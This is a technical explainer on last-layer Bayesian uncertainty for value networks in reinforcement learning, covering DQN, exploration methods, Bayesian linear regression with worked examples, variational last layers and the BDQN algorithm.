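# Last-layer Bayesian uncertainty for value functions in reinforcement learning, and its limits

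## Value functions, value networks and two kinds of uncertainty

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to act from rewards. Many agents rely on a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow each possible action. In modern systems, a neural network computes this estimate. The estimate can be wrong because it comes from limited data, and an agent that can measure where it is likely to be wrong can better choose what to try next. Last-layer Bayesian uncertainty is one such measure, and it takes little compute. It treats only the weights in the network's last layer as unknown and uses a formula from linear regression to compute a probability distribution over them.

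### The Q-function

At each time step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a numerical reward r and a next state s′. In a video game, the state might be the last few screens, the action a joystick move, and the reward the change in score. The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random.

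The agent wants a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return. The Q-function is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on:

Q^π(s,a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

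The expectation averages over all the chance in the environment and in the policy, so Q^π(s,a) is a single number even where the return varies a great deal from one attempt to the next. Splitting off the first reward gives the Bellman equation, in which a′ is the action that π picks in s′:

Q^π(s,a) = E[ r + γQ^π(s′,a′) ]

The best possible policy has a Q-function of its own, Q⋆, and for it the next action is simply the best one:

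Q⋆(s,a) = E[ r + γ max_a′ Q⋆(s′,a′) ]

An agent that knows Q⋆ needs nothing else to choose the best action in any state, since it is the one with the highest Q⋆. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) explain that they study uncertainty about Q⋆ in particular because it bears directly on which action to take.

### Training a deep Q-network

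In a small problem, the agent can keep a table with one Q-value for each state and action. When the states are images, the table would be far too large. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced it with a neural network with weights θ, called a deep Q-network (DQN), and trained the network on the screens of seven Atari games. The training loop now usually runs as follows:

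1. In state s the agent takes the action with the highest predicted value, except that with a small probability ε it takes a random one. The name for this rule is ε-greedy. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.
2. The agent stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, a memory of recent experience. Theirs held a million frames.
3. It draws a small random batch from the buffer (32 transitions) and computes a label for each: y = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′;θ⁻). If the episode ended at that step, the label is just r.
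4. It adjusts θ by a gradient step that shrinks (y − Q(s,a;θ))² while y stays fixed.

The replay buffer lets the agent learn from each transition many times, and drawing from it at random breaks up the correlation between consecutive frames, which look almost alike. The weights θ⁻ in the label belong to a target network, a copy of the main network that the algorithm updates only periodically. Without the copy, every gradient step would move the label along with the prediction. The 2015 version of DQN added the target network, which Mnih and colleagues' 2013 algorithm lacked. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), the replay buffer and the target network both improved performance dramatically.

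The label y is a bootstrapped target that combines observed data with the network's own estimate. Suppose r = 0, γ = 0.9 and the target network estimates the best next value as 10. The label is then 9. If the true next value is 4, the label should have been 3.6, but the error can't be detected from this transition alone. Tutorials often describe DQN as supervised regression on such targets. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that this description needs care, because the agent's own behaviour generates the data and the labels depend on the function the agent is trying to learn.

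### Feature map and last layer

The output layer of a DQN is linear, with one output per action. The network therefore splits into two parts:

Q(s,a) = φ(s)ᵀw_a

The feature map φ(s) consists of all the layers before the last, which turn a state into a vector of numbers. The last layer has one weight vector w_a for each action, and the prediction for action a is the sum of the features weighted by w_a. All actions share φ and differ only in their weights. *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DQN in this form.

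In the 2013 Atari network, φ(s) has 256 entries, so each action has 256 weights and a constant. With 18 actions, the most in those games, the last layer has about 4,600 parameters. The layers beneath it have about 676,000, calculated from the dimensions that Mnih and colleagues list. A method that treats only the last layer as uncertain puts a distribution on less than one percent of the network's parameters. The problem then has an exact solution, because the prediction is linear in w when φ is fixed. Linear value functions were the norm before deep learning, when researchers designed the features by hand.

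### Limited data and random outcomes

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data and shrinks as data arrive. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the returns that comes from the environment and remains however much the agent learns. *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lockwood and Si, 2022) illustrates both with games. The shuffle in poker is aleatoric, because practice cannot make it predictable. Chess has no such randomness, but an agent that has never played a certain opening has little basis for valuing it, and this uncertainty shrinks as the agent plays the opening more. The review adds that the distinction is not absolute, because an extra input feature can make apparent noise predictable. In a value network, anything that affects the returns but is not encoded in φ will therefore look like noise.

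A coin toss illustrates both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose heads pays 1 and tails pays 0, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over the probability of heads. Its posterior (the distribution over that probability given the data) has a standard deviation of about 0.22 after one head and one tail, 0.05 after fifty of each, and 0.005 after five thousand of each. The standard deviation of a single payoff is 0.5 throughout. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) uses a coin in this way to separate Bayesian uncertainty from distributional reinforcement learning, in which the network predicts the whole distribution of returns rather than only its mean. Trained on the coin, such a network ends up with half its mass at 0 and half at 1, which correctly describes the payoff but doesn't show how uncertain the agent is about the probability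 of heads. Its predicted spread also may not be large where data are scarce, because the training loss acts only on states in the buffer and the spread elsewhere depends on how the network extrapolates.

An agent that confuses the two kinds of uncertainty can lose reward indefinitely. In another example from the same paper, one action pays 1 or 0 with equal chance and the other always pays 1 − ε, where ε is a fixed number below one half, unrelated to the exploration rate. The agent has complete information, so there is nothing left to explore. If it draws one outcome from each return distribution and takes the action with the higher draw, it picks the gamble half the time, forever. At ε = 0.1 it loses 0.2 per step on average. A bonus for uncertain actions fails similarly when it uses the spread of returns. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023), in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation*,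 point out that the agent would then keep selecting whichever action has the noisiest return.

One could object that a half-trained distributional network does carry some epistemic information, since its errors widen or distort the predicted distribution. That is true, but the two sources come mixed. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) shows the mixture in a simple learning problem and describes it as hard to split, though the part due to estimation error fades over training. The algebra makes the difficulty plain. Write m for the true mean of the target y in a given state and action. Then

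E[(y − Q)²] = E[(y − m)²] + (m − Q)²

The first term on the right remains even for a perfect predictor. The second is the epistemic part, which *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) also defines as total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty. A single network can estimate the left side from its own errors, but splitting it into the two terms requires m, which is unknown.

In practice the learned spread may not even describe the randomness well. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) restarted small Atari-like games from saved states, 2,000 times per action, and checked whether the real returns matched the differences in risk that trained distributional networks predicted between an agent's two best actions. For QR-DQN, a standard method, the real returns refuted 66 to 84 percent of the strongest predicted differences, depending on the game, and the predicted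 and real differences were almost uncorrelated. The same procedure found a correlation of 0.92 on a test corridor with gambles of known size, so it can detect real risk where it exists. Pretrained QR-DQN agents showed a similar pattern on two full-scale Atari games, and on Breakout the real returns refuted every one of the strongest predicted differences. The audit covers only relative risk. Distributional agents do often score well, but their scores are not evidence that the learned spread describes the randomness of returns.

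### What an agent does with value uncertainty

Suppose an agent can estimate its epistemic uncertainty and must choose between two actions. Action A has an estimated value of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and action B has an estimated value of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A greedy agent takes A and may never learn whether B is better.

Thompson sampling draws one value function from the posterior and acts as if it were true. With independent Gaussian errors, B has the higher value in about 35 percent of draws, so the agent tries B about that often. If B really is worse, the agent tries it less as data accumulate. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) classifies the method as probability matching, because it takes each action with the probability that the action is best. When decisions have delayed consequences,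 the agent should keep one draw for a whole episode, because a new draw at every step mixes different plans and carries out none of them.

An optimistic agent scores each action by its estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty, typically β standard deviations. At β = 1, action B scores 1.3 and A scores 1.1, so the agent tries B. Either B turns out to be good, or the agent learns that it isn't and the bonus shrinks.

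In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour, with little or no chance to act for itself. Here it should subtract uncertainty from its value estimates instead of adding it. The maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, since E[max Q] is at least max E[Q]. An agent that interacts with the world will try the overrated action and get a lower return than estimated, which corrects the estimate. Offline, nothing corrects it, and the bootstrapped targets pass the error on to earlier states. Subtracting the standard deviation gives 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, so the agent chooses A, which the data support better. Lockwood and Si call uncertainty estimation essential for offline reinforcement learning.

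### Why random actions are not enough

Most deep reinforcement learning uses none of this. Diaz-Bone and colleagues noted in September 2026 that practical algorithms still explore largely by randomly perturbing single actions, each independently of the last. A chain of states shows why this can be a problem. In *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014) number the states 1 to N. The agent starts each episode in state 1, can move left or right, and has N − 1 steps. Only state N gives a reward, which is 1.

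Until the agent first reaches state N, every reward in its data is zero, so its fitted values are all zero and it moves at random. To reach state N it must choose to move right N − 1 times in a row, which happens with probability 2^−(N−1) in each episode. For N = 10 that is one episode in 512, for N = 20 one in about half a million, and for N = 50 one in 560 trillion. In their version a move to the right also fails with probability 1/N, which makes success nearly three times less likely. A common variant starts the agent in the second state and puts a tiny reward at the near end. *Provable and Practical* (2023), for example, uses 0.001 there and 1 at the far end. This is harder for ε-greedy, because the agent soon finds the tiny reward and its greedy moves then lead away from the large one.

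Directing exploration at whatever is uncertain is not enough to fix this. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) turns the chain into an N × N grid called the "deep sea". The agent starts in the top left corner and drops one row per step, going left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal probability, and each move right along the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N. The agent must also learn, separately in each cell, which of its two buttons means right. An agent that values only immediate information gives up early, because once it has identified the buttons in the first cell, moving right there brings a small negative reward and no new information at that step. Exploring through random disturbances takes on the order of 2^N episodes.

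An optimistic agent assumes there is treasure until it sees otherwise. It heads right wherever it has identified the button and learns at least one new cell on the diagonal per episode, so it finishes within N episodes. Thompson sampling draws "treasure" in about half of the episodes and then behaves like the optimistic agent, so it needs about 2N. Osband and colleagues call this behavior deep exploration, meaning that the agent considers both what an action reveals immediately and how it positions the agent to learn later, and will accept losses for several steps to reach an informative state.

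The exponential figure comes from a deliberately constructed worst case. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) remark in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* that in many Atari games small rewards always mark part of the best strategy, which may be why ε-greedy does so well there. Their chain experiments support keeping a single draw throughout an episode. An agent that sampled one value function per episode kept learning at a reasonable pace as the chain grew, but an otherwise identical agent that sampled anew at every step did not. Both agents had an estimate of uncertainty, so that alone was not enough. The agent in the top left corner of the grid also needs its uncertainty about the chest to be reflected in the value of its first move, N steps before it could open the chest.

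## Bayesian linear regression on the last layer

To carry its uncertainty about a distant chest back to its first move, an agent must first be able to quantify the uncertainty of a single value estimate. Bayesian linear regression can do this if the feature map φ is known. It returns a distribution over the weights, whereas ordinary linear regression returns only the single best set.

### From prior to posterior

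Each action has its own weight vector, so the regression runs separately for each action. The data for one action are the N transitions in which the agent chose it. Transition i has a feature vector φ(sᵢ) with d entries and a label yᵢ. The feature vectors form the rows of an N × d matrix Φ, and the labels form a vector y. The last layer's constant is the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, so it needs no separate treatment.

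The model has a prior and a noise assumption:

w ~ N(0, σ_p² I)

yᵢ = φ(sᵢ)ᵀw + εᵢ, εᵢ ~ N(0, σ_n²)

Before any data arrive, each weight has an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_p. Each label equals the true value plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_n. Q-learning satisfies these assumptions only loosely, because its labels contain the network's own estimates.

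Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the labels. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log p(w | Φ, y) = −|y − Φw|² / (2σ_n²) − |w|² / (2σ_p²) + constant

Multiplying out the first square and collecting the terms that contain w gives

−½ wᵀ(ΦᵀΦ/σ_n² + I/σ_p²)w + wᵀΦᵀy/σ_n² + constant

The logarithm of a Gaussian density with mean m and covariance Σ has the same shape, −½ wᵀΣ⁻¹w + wᵀΣ⁻¹m + constant. Matching the two expressions term by term gives the posterior:

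Σ = (ΦᵀΦ/σ_n² + I/σ_p²)⁻¹

m = ΣΦᵀy/σ_n²

The result is much older than deep learning. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) cover it in the *Regression* chapter of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, where they also point out that m is the solution of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar, 2018) puts this posterior on the last layer of a Q-network.

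The value of a state is Q = φᵀw, a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean is φᵀm and its variance is

Var[Q] = φᵀΣφ

which is shorthand for the sum of φⱼφₖΣⱼₖ over all pairs of features j and k. Each feature enters the mean once and the variance twice. Doubling the feature vector therefore doubles the estimate and its standard deviation, but multiplies the variance by four. The length of φ(s) thus matters as well as its direction. A state that barely activates the features has a low variance even if the agent has never been there.

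φᵀΣφ is only the epistemic variance, which is the uncertainty about the true value. The variance for predicting the next label also includes the noise, so it is φᵀΣφ + σ_n². An exploring agent should leave σ_n² out, as the gamble with equal odds illustrated.

### Nine visits and then one more

Suppose there are two features and σ_p = σ_n = 1. The agent has visited states with the feature vector (1,0) nine times and nothing else. Then ΦᵀΦ = diag(9, 0), a diagonal matrix with 9 and 0 on its diagonal. Adding the identity gives diag(10, 1), and inverting gives Σ = diag(0.1, 1). The value variances at three points are:

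- at (1,0), 0.1
- at (0,1), 1, the same as before any data arrived
- at (0.6, 0.8), 0.36 × 0.1 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.676

The point (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, like the other two. It lies partly along the direction the agent has explored and mostly along the one it hasn't, so its variance is between theirs.

Now the agent visits (0.6, 0.8) once. It could add a row to Φ and invert again, but there is a shortcut. A new observation adds φφᵀ/σ_n² to Σ⁻¹, and φφᵀ is a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse directly:

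Σ_new = Σ − Σφφᵀ Σ / (σ_n² + φᵀΣφ)

Here Σφ = (0.06, 0.8) and the denominator is 1.676. The resulting matrix has 0.098 and 0.618 on its diagonal and −0.029 in both off-diagonal entries. The table shows the effect.

| Feature vector | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| (0,1) | 1.000 | 0.618 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.676 | 0.403 |

A single visit reduced the variance at the visited point by 40 percent. It also reduced the variance at (0,1), which the agent has never visited, by 38 percent, because the two feature vectors mostly overlap.

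The mean has a matching update. With e for the difference between the new label and the old prediction φᵀm,

m_new = m + Σφ e / (σ_n² + φᵀΣφ)

If the first nine labels averaged 2, m = (1.8, 0). The first component is a little below 2 because the prior pulls the weights towards zero. The prediction at (0.6, 0.8) is 1.08. A label of 3 there gives e = 1.92 and raises the prediction to 1.85. Processing the observations one at a time, in any order, gives exactly the same posterior as processing them all together.

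The update takes on the order of d² operations, compared with d³ for a fresh inversion. With the 256 features of the first Atari network, Σ has about 65,000 entries per action, or 1.2 million for 18 actions. Because Σ is symmetric, only about 600,000 of these are distinct, which is comparable to the 680,000 parameters in the whole network. Repeated subtraction also accumulates rounding error, and Σ can eventually stop being a valid covariance matrix. Brunzema, Jordahn and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization via Continual Variational Last Layer Training*, avoid the subtraction by storing a triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ⁻¹ and applying the rank-one change to L, which still takes on the order of d² operations.

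### A soft visit count

The simplest feature map is one-hot. Each state has its own feature, which equals 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, so the network is just a table. Then ΦᵀΦ is diagonal, and its entry for state s is n(s), the number of times the agent took the action there. The variance becomes

φᵀΣφ = σ_n² / (n(s) + λ), λ = σ_n²/σ_p²

The variance is inversely proportional to the visit count plus λ, so the prior has the same effect as λ extra visits. With σ_p = σ_n = 1, a state with nine visits has variance 1/10, as (1,0) did in the example.

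O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, start from least squares with no prior. They assume that the labels are independent with unit variance, and find that the estimate at φ has variance φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ. They use this variance in place of the inverse count in problems where exact counts are useless because the agent hardly ever sees the same state twice. It is the formula above with σ_n = 1 and an infinitely wide prior. In practice, the method needs a prior. After nine visits to (1,0), ΦᵀΦ = diag(9, 0) has no inverse, so least squares gives no finite variance at (0,1). O'Donoghue and colleagues start their algorithm from a multiple of the identity matrix, which acts as a prior.

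The count reading holds for any features. Rearranging the rank-one update shows that one observation at a point always changes its variance v by the same rule:

1/v_new = 1/v + 1/σ_n²

With σ_n = σ_p = 1 and feature vectors of length 1, one can therefore read 1/v − 1 as an effective number of visits. At (0.6, 0.8), this number was 0.48 after the nine visits to (1,0) and 1.48 after the visit to (0.6, 0.8) itself. That visit also raised the effective number of visits by 0.62 at (0,1) and by 0.22 at (1,0).

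Whether such a count is useful depends on φ. O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that training makes the features reflect what affects the return. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, two screens with the ball in different positions should have different feature vectors, while a change of background should make little difference. The count would then track novelty that matters for the task. This argument requires ignoring uncertainty about φ, as they acknowledge.

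### Overlapping features and correlated errors

The off-diagonal entries of Σ and the overlap between feature vectors together determine how the errors at two states are related. For states s and s′ and the same action,

Cov[Q(s), Q(s′)] = φ(s)ᵀΣφ(s′)

Before any data arrive, the covariance between the errors at s and s′ is σ_p²φ(s)ᵀφ(s′). It is zero when the feature vectors are orthogonal and large when they point the same way. After the nine visits to (1,0) in the example, the errors at (0.6, 0.8) and (0,1) had a correlation of 0.97, so if one estimate is too low, the other very likely is too. The correlation between the errors at (0.6, 0.8) and (1,0) was only 0.23, because the visits had already given a fairly precise estimate of the one weight that affects both values.

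Data can also create correlations between states that had none. After the tenth visit, the errors at (1,0) and (0,1) have a correlation of −0.12 because the new label constrained the sum 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂. If w₁ is higher than its estimate, w₂ is probably lower than its own.

With one-hot features, each state has an independent error, so a visit teaches the agent about that state only. In the model above, the agent also learns about each action separately, whatever the features, because each action has its own w and Σ. For example, seeing what happens after a move to the left doesn't reduce uncertainty about moving right.

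An agent that samples weights from the posterior accounts for these covariances automatically. It computes a matrix C with CCᵀ = Σ, fills a vector z with independent standard Gaussian numbers, and sets w = m + Cz. The same sampled weights determine the value of every state. In the example, after nine visits, a draw with w₂ = 1.5 raises the value of (0,1) by 1.5 and that of (0.6, 0.8) by 1.2. An optimistic agent instead adds β√(φᵀΣφ) to each estimate. *Spectral Bellman Method* (2025), which learns a representation designed for this kind of regression, samples the weights from such a posterior before each rollout and notes that upper-confidence exploration works with the same covariance.

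### The same model as a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(s, s′) specifies the covariance between the values at s and s′. Since Q(s) = φ(s)ᵀw and w is Gaussian, the last-layer model is a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel

k(s, s′) = σ_p² φ(s)ᵀφ(s′)

or simply φ(s)ᵀφ(s′) when σ_p = 1. Predictions can then do without weights altogether. Let K be the N × N matrix of kernel values between all visited states, and let k⋆ be the vector of kernel values between a new state s and the visited ones. The variance at s is

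k(s, s) − k⋆ᵀ(K + σ_n² I)⁻¹k⋆

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the amount by which the data reduce it, which is never negative. In the example, K is a 9 × 9 matrix of ones, and for the point (0.6, 0.8) all nine entries of k⋆ are 0.6. The second term is therefore 0.36 × 9/10 = 0.324, and the posterior variance is 1 − 0.324 = 0.676, as before.

The two forms give identical results, but the weight form inverts a d × d matrix and the kernel form inverts an N × N matrix. With 256 features and a replay buffer of a million transitions, only the weight form is practical.

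The squared exponential, the usual textbook kernel for Gaussian processes, falls off with the distance between inputs, and Rasmussen and Williams show that its error bars widen back to the prior level away from the data. It corresponds to linear regression with infinitely many features. The last-layer kernel has only d features, so N observations can determine the whole function once they cover all d directions well. The variance is then small at every state whose feature vector has a normal length, however different that state looks on the screen. Distance between states affects the variance only to the extent that φ preserves it.

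### Labels do not enter Σ

The vector y appears in the formula for m but not in the formula for Σ, so with fixed noise variance, the covariance depends only on which features the agent has visited and how often. Rasmussen and Williams describe this as a property of the Gaussian distribution.

In the example, the nine labels at (1,0) could all have been 2, or they could have ranged from −20 to 24 and averaged 2. The estimate there would be 1.8 and the variance 0.1 in both cases. If the tenth label, at (0.6, 0.8), had been 300 instead of 3, it would have been more than 200 standard deviations from the model's prediction of 1.08. The update would move the estimate there to about 122, and the variance would still drop to 0.403. A person would conclude that something is badly wrong with the model and become less certain, but the formula can't do this because its variance doesn't depend on the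 labels.

This lets an agent compute how much a visit will reduce its uncertainty before it makes the visit. But the labels in Q-learning vary widely in quality, and a poor bootstrapped guess reduces φᵀΣφ by as much as an observed final reward if the two have the same features.

Labels can still affect the uncertainty indirectly. Training fits φ to the labels, so Φ depends on them, and so does the noise scale σ_n if a method estimates it from the prediction errors. But a single σ_n applies to all states, so one surprising label raises the variance in every direction the agent has explored, including at states where its predictions have been accurate.

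### What the two scales do

The prior scale σ_p determines how uncertain the agent is where it has no data. For a feature vector of length 1, the prior puts about 95 percent of its probability on values between −2σ_p and 2σ_p. If returns are in the hundreds and σ_p = 1, the uncertainty at a new state is tiny compared with the differences in value between actions, so it will hardly affect behaviour.

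The noise scale σ_n determines how much the agent learns from each label. The next table repeats the example for four settings, after nine visits to (1,0) with labels that average 2.

| σ_p | σ_n | Estimate at (1,0) | Variance at (1,0) | Variance at (0,1) | Variance at (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.38 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.95 | 0.11 | 4.00 | 2.60 |
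| 2 | 2 | 1.80 | 0.40 | 4.00 | 2.70 |

Raising σ_n alone triples the variance at the visited point and leaves the unvisited one unchanged. Raising σ_p alone does almost the reverse. Doubling both quadruples every variance but leaves the estimate the same. The estimate depends only on the ratio λ = σ_n²/σ_p², so the overall scale can be used to control exploration, and people tend to use it that way. In their Atari experiments, O'Donoghue and colleagues multiplied the standard deviations that their agent derived from φᵀΣφ by 0.01, a value chosen by a parameter sweep, and by 0.016 for the hard exploration game Montezuma's Revenge. The scaled value is no longer a literal standard deviation, but it still ranks states by how well the data cover them.

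One can also infer the scales from data by maximizing the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of all the labels after averaging over w:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ_n² I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + σ_n² I) − (N/2) log 2π

The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalizes a model that could have fitted almost anything. The noise estimate depends on the rest of the model, as Rasmussen and Williams show with data generated from a squared-exponential process with a noise level of 0.1. They refitted the data with the wrong length-scale, which is the distance over which the function changes noticeably. When the length-scale was too short, the best noise estimate was 0.00005, because the model could bend through every point. When it was too long, the estimate was 0.89, and most of the real variation was attributed to noise. In a value network, the learned features φ have the same role as the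 length-scale, so a fitted σ_n will absorb whatever φ fails to encode.

### Variational Bayesian last layers

Maximizing the marginal likelihood is awkward for a deep network because each exact gradient requires a pass over the whole dataset, and small random batches give biased gradients. Flexible features can also overfit this objective and leave the posterior far too narrow. A common workaround is to train the network normally and compute Σ afterwards, with σ_p and σ_n set by hand.

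Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, instead make the posterior part of the network. Its mean w̄ and covariance S become trainable parameters, alongside the weights of φ and the noise variance. The training objective is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. Leaving out the priors on the network's weights and on the noise, it is the sum over transitions of

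log N(yᵢ | w̄ᵀφᵢ, σ_n²) − φᵢᵀSφᵢ / (2σ_n²)

minus a single penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior N(0, σ_p² I) to N(w̄, S), which measures how far the learned distribution has moved from the prior. The logarithm is the usual squared error in another form. The next term arises because the squared error of a random weight vector is, on average, (yᵢ − w̄ᵀφᵢ)² + φᵢᵀSφᵢ. Everything is in closed form, so training needs no sampling, and because the data enter as a sum, small batches give unbiased gradients.

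Keeping only the parts of the objective that contain S leaves

−½ trace[S(ΦᵀΦ/σ_n² + I/σ_p²)] + ½ log det S

The trace term pushes S towards zero, and the determinant term keeps it from reaching zero. The maximum is at S = (ΦᵀΦ/σ_n² + I/σ_p²)⁻¹, which is Σ. Brunzema and colleagues prove that, in general, the best variational posterior for fixed features is the exact regression posterior. This lets them apply only the rank-one update when a new data point is likely enough under the current model, and retrain the whole network otherwise.

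The noise variance σ_n² is a single learned number. Without a prior on it, the objective is highest when σ_n² equals the average of (yᵢ − w̄ᵀφᵢ)² + φᵢᵀSφᵢ, the squared error plus the remaining uncertainty about the value. Harrison and colleagues add an inverse-Wishart prior, a distribution over variances that keeps the estimate away from extremes. They rescale the labels to roughly unit variance and fix the prior on the weights at mean zero and σ_p = 1 instead of learning σ_p. Brunzema and colleagues call this the main difference from last-layer Laplace approximations, which compute the same kind of covariance after ordinary training and typically also tune the prior. The fixed prior is a weak point for a value network, because returns grow as the agent improves, and a scale that suited the early labels may not suit the later ones.

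Harrison and colleagues compared their layer with a Bayesian last layer that maximizes the exact marginal likelihood and learns its prior. Across six small regression datasets, their layer assigned higher probability to the test data on three, lower on two and the same on one. It fell furthest behind on a dataset about the energy use of buildings, where its typical error was also nearly twice as large. They suggest that the fixed prior regularized their model more strongly.

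The test closest to reinforcement learning was the wheel bandit, a five-action problem in which a random point in a disc determines which action is best. Each action gives its reward immediately, so the labels are real rewards and the regression model suits the problem. On the easiest version, a Thompson sampling agent with the variational layer had 0.46 percent of a random agent's regret (the reward lost relative to always choosing the best action), compared with 1.10 percent for exact regression on a network's learned features. On the hardest version, where high rewards are rarest, the figures were 24 and 53 percent. In the last 500 steps the gap was much smaller on most versions. The variational layer therefore seems to help mainly by exploring better early on, although the baseline figures come from an earlier benchmark, which Snoek co-wrote.

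The Gaussian noise model makes the learned σ_n sensitive to outliers. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) shows that a label ten standard deviations from the prediction produces a gradient of magnitude 99/σ_n with respect to σ_n, so one such label can dominate a training step and inflate the noise estimate. The paper trains on a different score, whose gradient with respect to σ_n never exceeds about 0.56 in magnitude. Rare large rewards are common in the problems where exploration is hardest, and there an inflated noise estimate would make the agent learn less from every other label. A very small noise estimate also causes trouble, because small changes in the features then produce very large gradients. Harrison and colleagues had to cap the gradients to keep late training stable.

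They also report that the optimizers momentum SGD and AdamW both trained the layer well but produced different uncertainty far from the data. The regression formula is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how training changed the features and scales. A variational last layer fits these jointly, but Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* that the distribution it learns covers only the final linear step.

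## Bayesian deep Q-networks and why the approach is common

Bayesian regression gives an agent a mean and a covariance matrix for its last-layer weights. To act on them, the agent also needs rules for when to recompute them, when to draw new weights and how to keep training the features in the meantime. The Bayesian deep Q-network (BDQN) of Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar provides the best-known set of these rules. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) calls it the canonical single-network architecture for Thompson sampling.

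### The algorithm line by line

BDQN modifies double DQN, a variant of DQN in which the main network picks the next action for the label and the target network evaluates it. This reduces the overestimation that comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates. BDQN keeps the layers that compute φ, which has 512 entries here. For each action it replaces the last-layer weights with a posterior mean m_a, a covariance matrix Σ_a and a current random draw w_a. On Atari the loop runs as follows:

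1. Every 100,000 steps, the agent takes 100,000 random transitions from a replay buffer that holds the latest million. It computes their features with the current φ and recomputes m_a and Σ_a for every action with the regression formula.
2. Every 1,000 steps, it draws a new w_a from N(m_a, Σ_a) for every action.
3. Every 10,000 steps, it copies φ into a target network φ⁻.
4. At each step, it takes the action with the highest w_aᵀφ(s) and stores the transition.
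5. Every four steps, it takes 32 random transitions from the buffer and labels each one y = r + γ m_âᵀφ⁻(s′), where â is the action with the highest w_aᵀφ(s′).
6. It then adjusts the weights of φ by a gradient step on (y − w_aᵀφ(s))².

The agent doesn't use ε-greedy exploration, so all its exploration comes from the random draws. Each draw lasts 1,000 steps, chosen to be about the length of an Atari episode, so that the agent can follow one plan for a while.

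In step 5, the random draw affects only the choice of â, and the value of â then comes from the posterior mean. BDQN extends an older linear method, randomized least-squares value iteration, which Osband and colleagues introduced in their 2014 paper on chains of states. The older method runs one Bayesian regression for each time step of the episode, from the last to the first, and builds each step's labels from the weights just sampled for the step after it. A high draw late in the episode therefore raises the labels of earlier steps, which doesn't happen in BDQN.

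### Sampled weights in the feature gradient

Step 6 uses the sampled weights in both the paper's pseudocode and its appendix, so the network learns features that suit a random last layer. With the label held fixed, the average of the loss over draws is (y − mᵀφ)² + φᵀΣφ, the same two terms as in the variational objective of Harrison and colleagues. Gradient descent therefore changes the features of replayed states in a way that reduces φᵀΣφ. Reducing this term isn't a mistake in itself, but it means an exploring agent's uncertainty about a state can fall without any new observation.

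The earlier example shows how. After nine visits to (1,0), m = (1.8, 0) and Σ = diag(0.1, 1), so the state with features (0.6, 0.8) has a predicted value of 1.08 and a variance of 0.676. Suppose its label is also 1.08. A gradient step with the mean weights would change nothing. Now take two equally likely draws, (1.8, 1.5) and (1.8, −1.5), and apply one gradient step of size 0.05 directly to φ:

| Weights in the gradient | New feature vector | Predicted value | Variance |
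|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (1.8, 0) | (0.600, 0.800) | 1.08 | 0.68 |
| Draw (1.8, 1.5) | (0.384, 0.620) | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Draw (1.8, −1.5) | (0.816, 0.620) | 1.47 | 0.45 |

The errors in the predicted value cancel on average, but the variance falls with either draw. In a real network, the training step also changes the weights that compute the features φ, so the features of other states change too.

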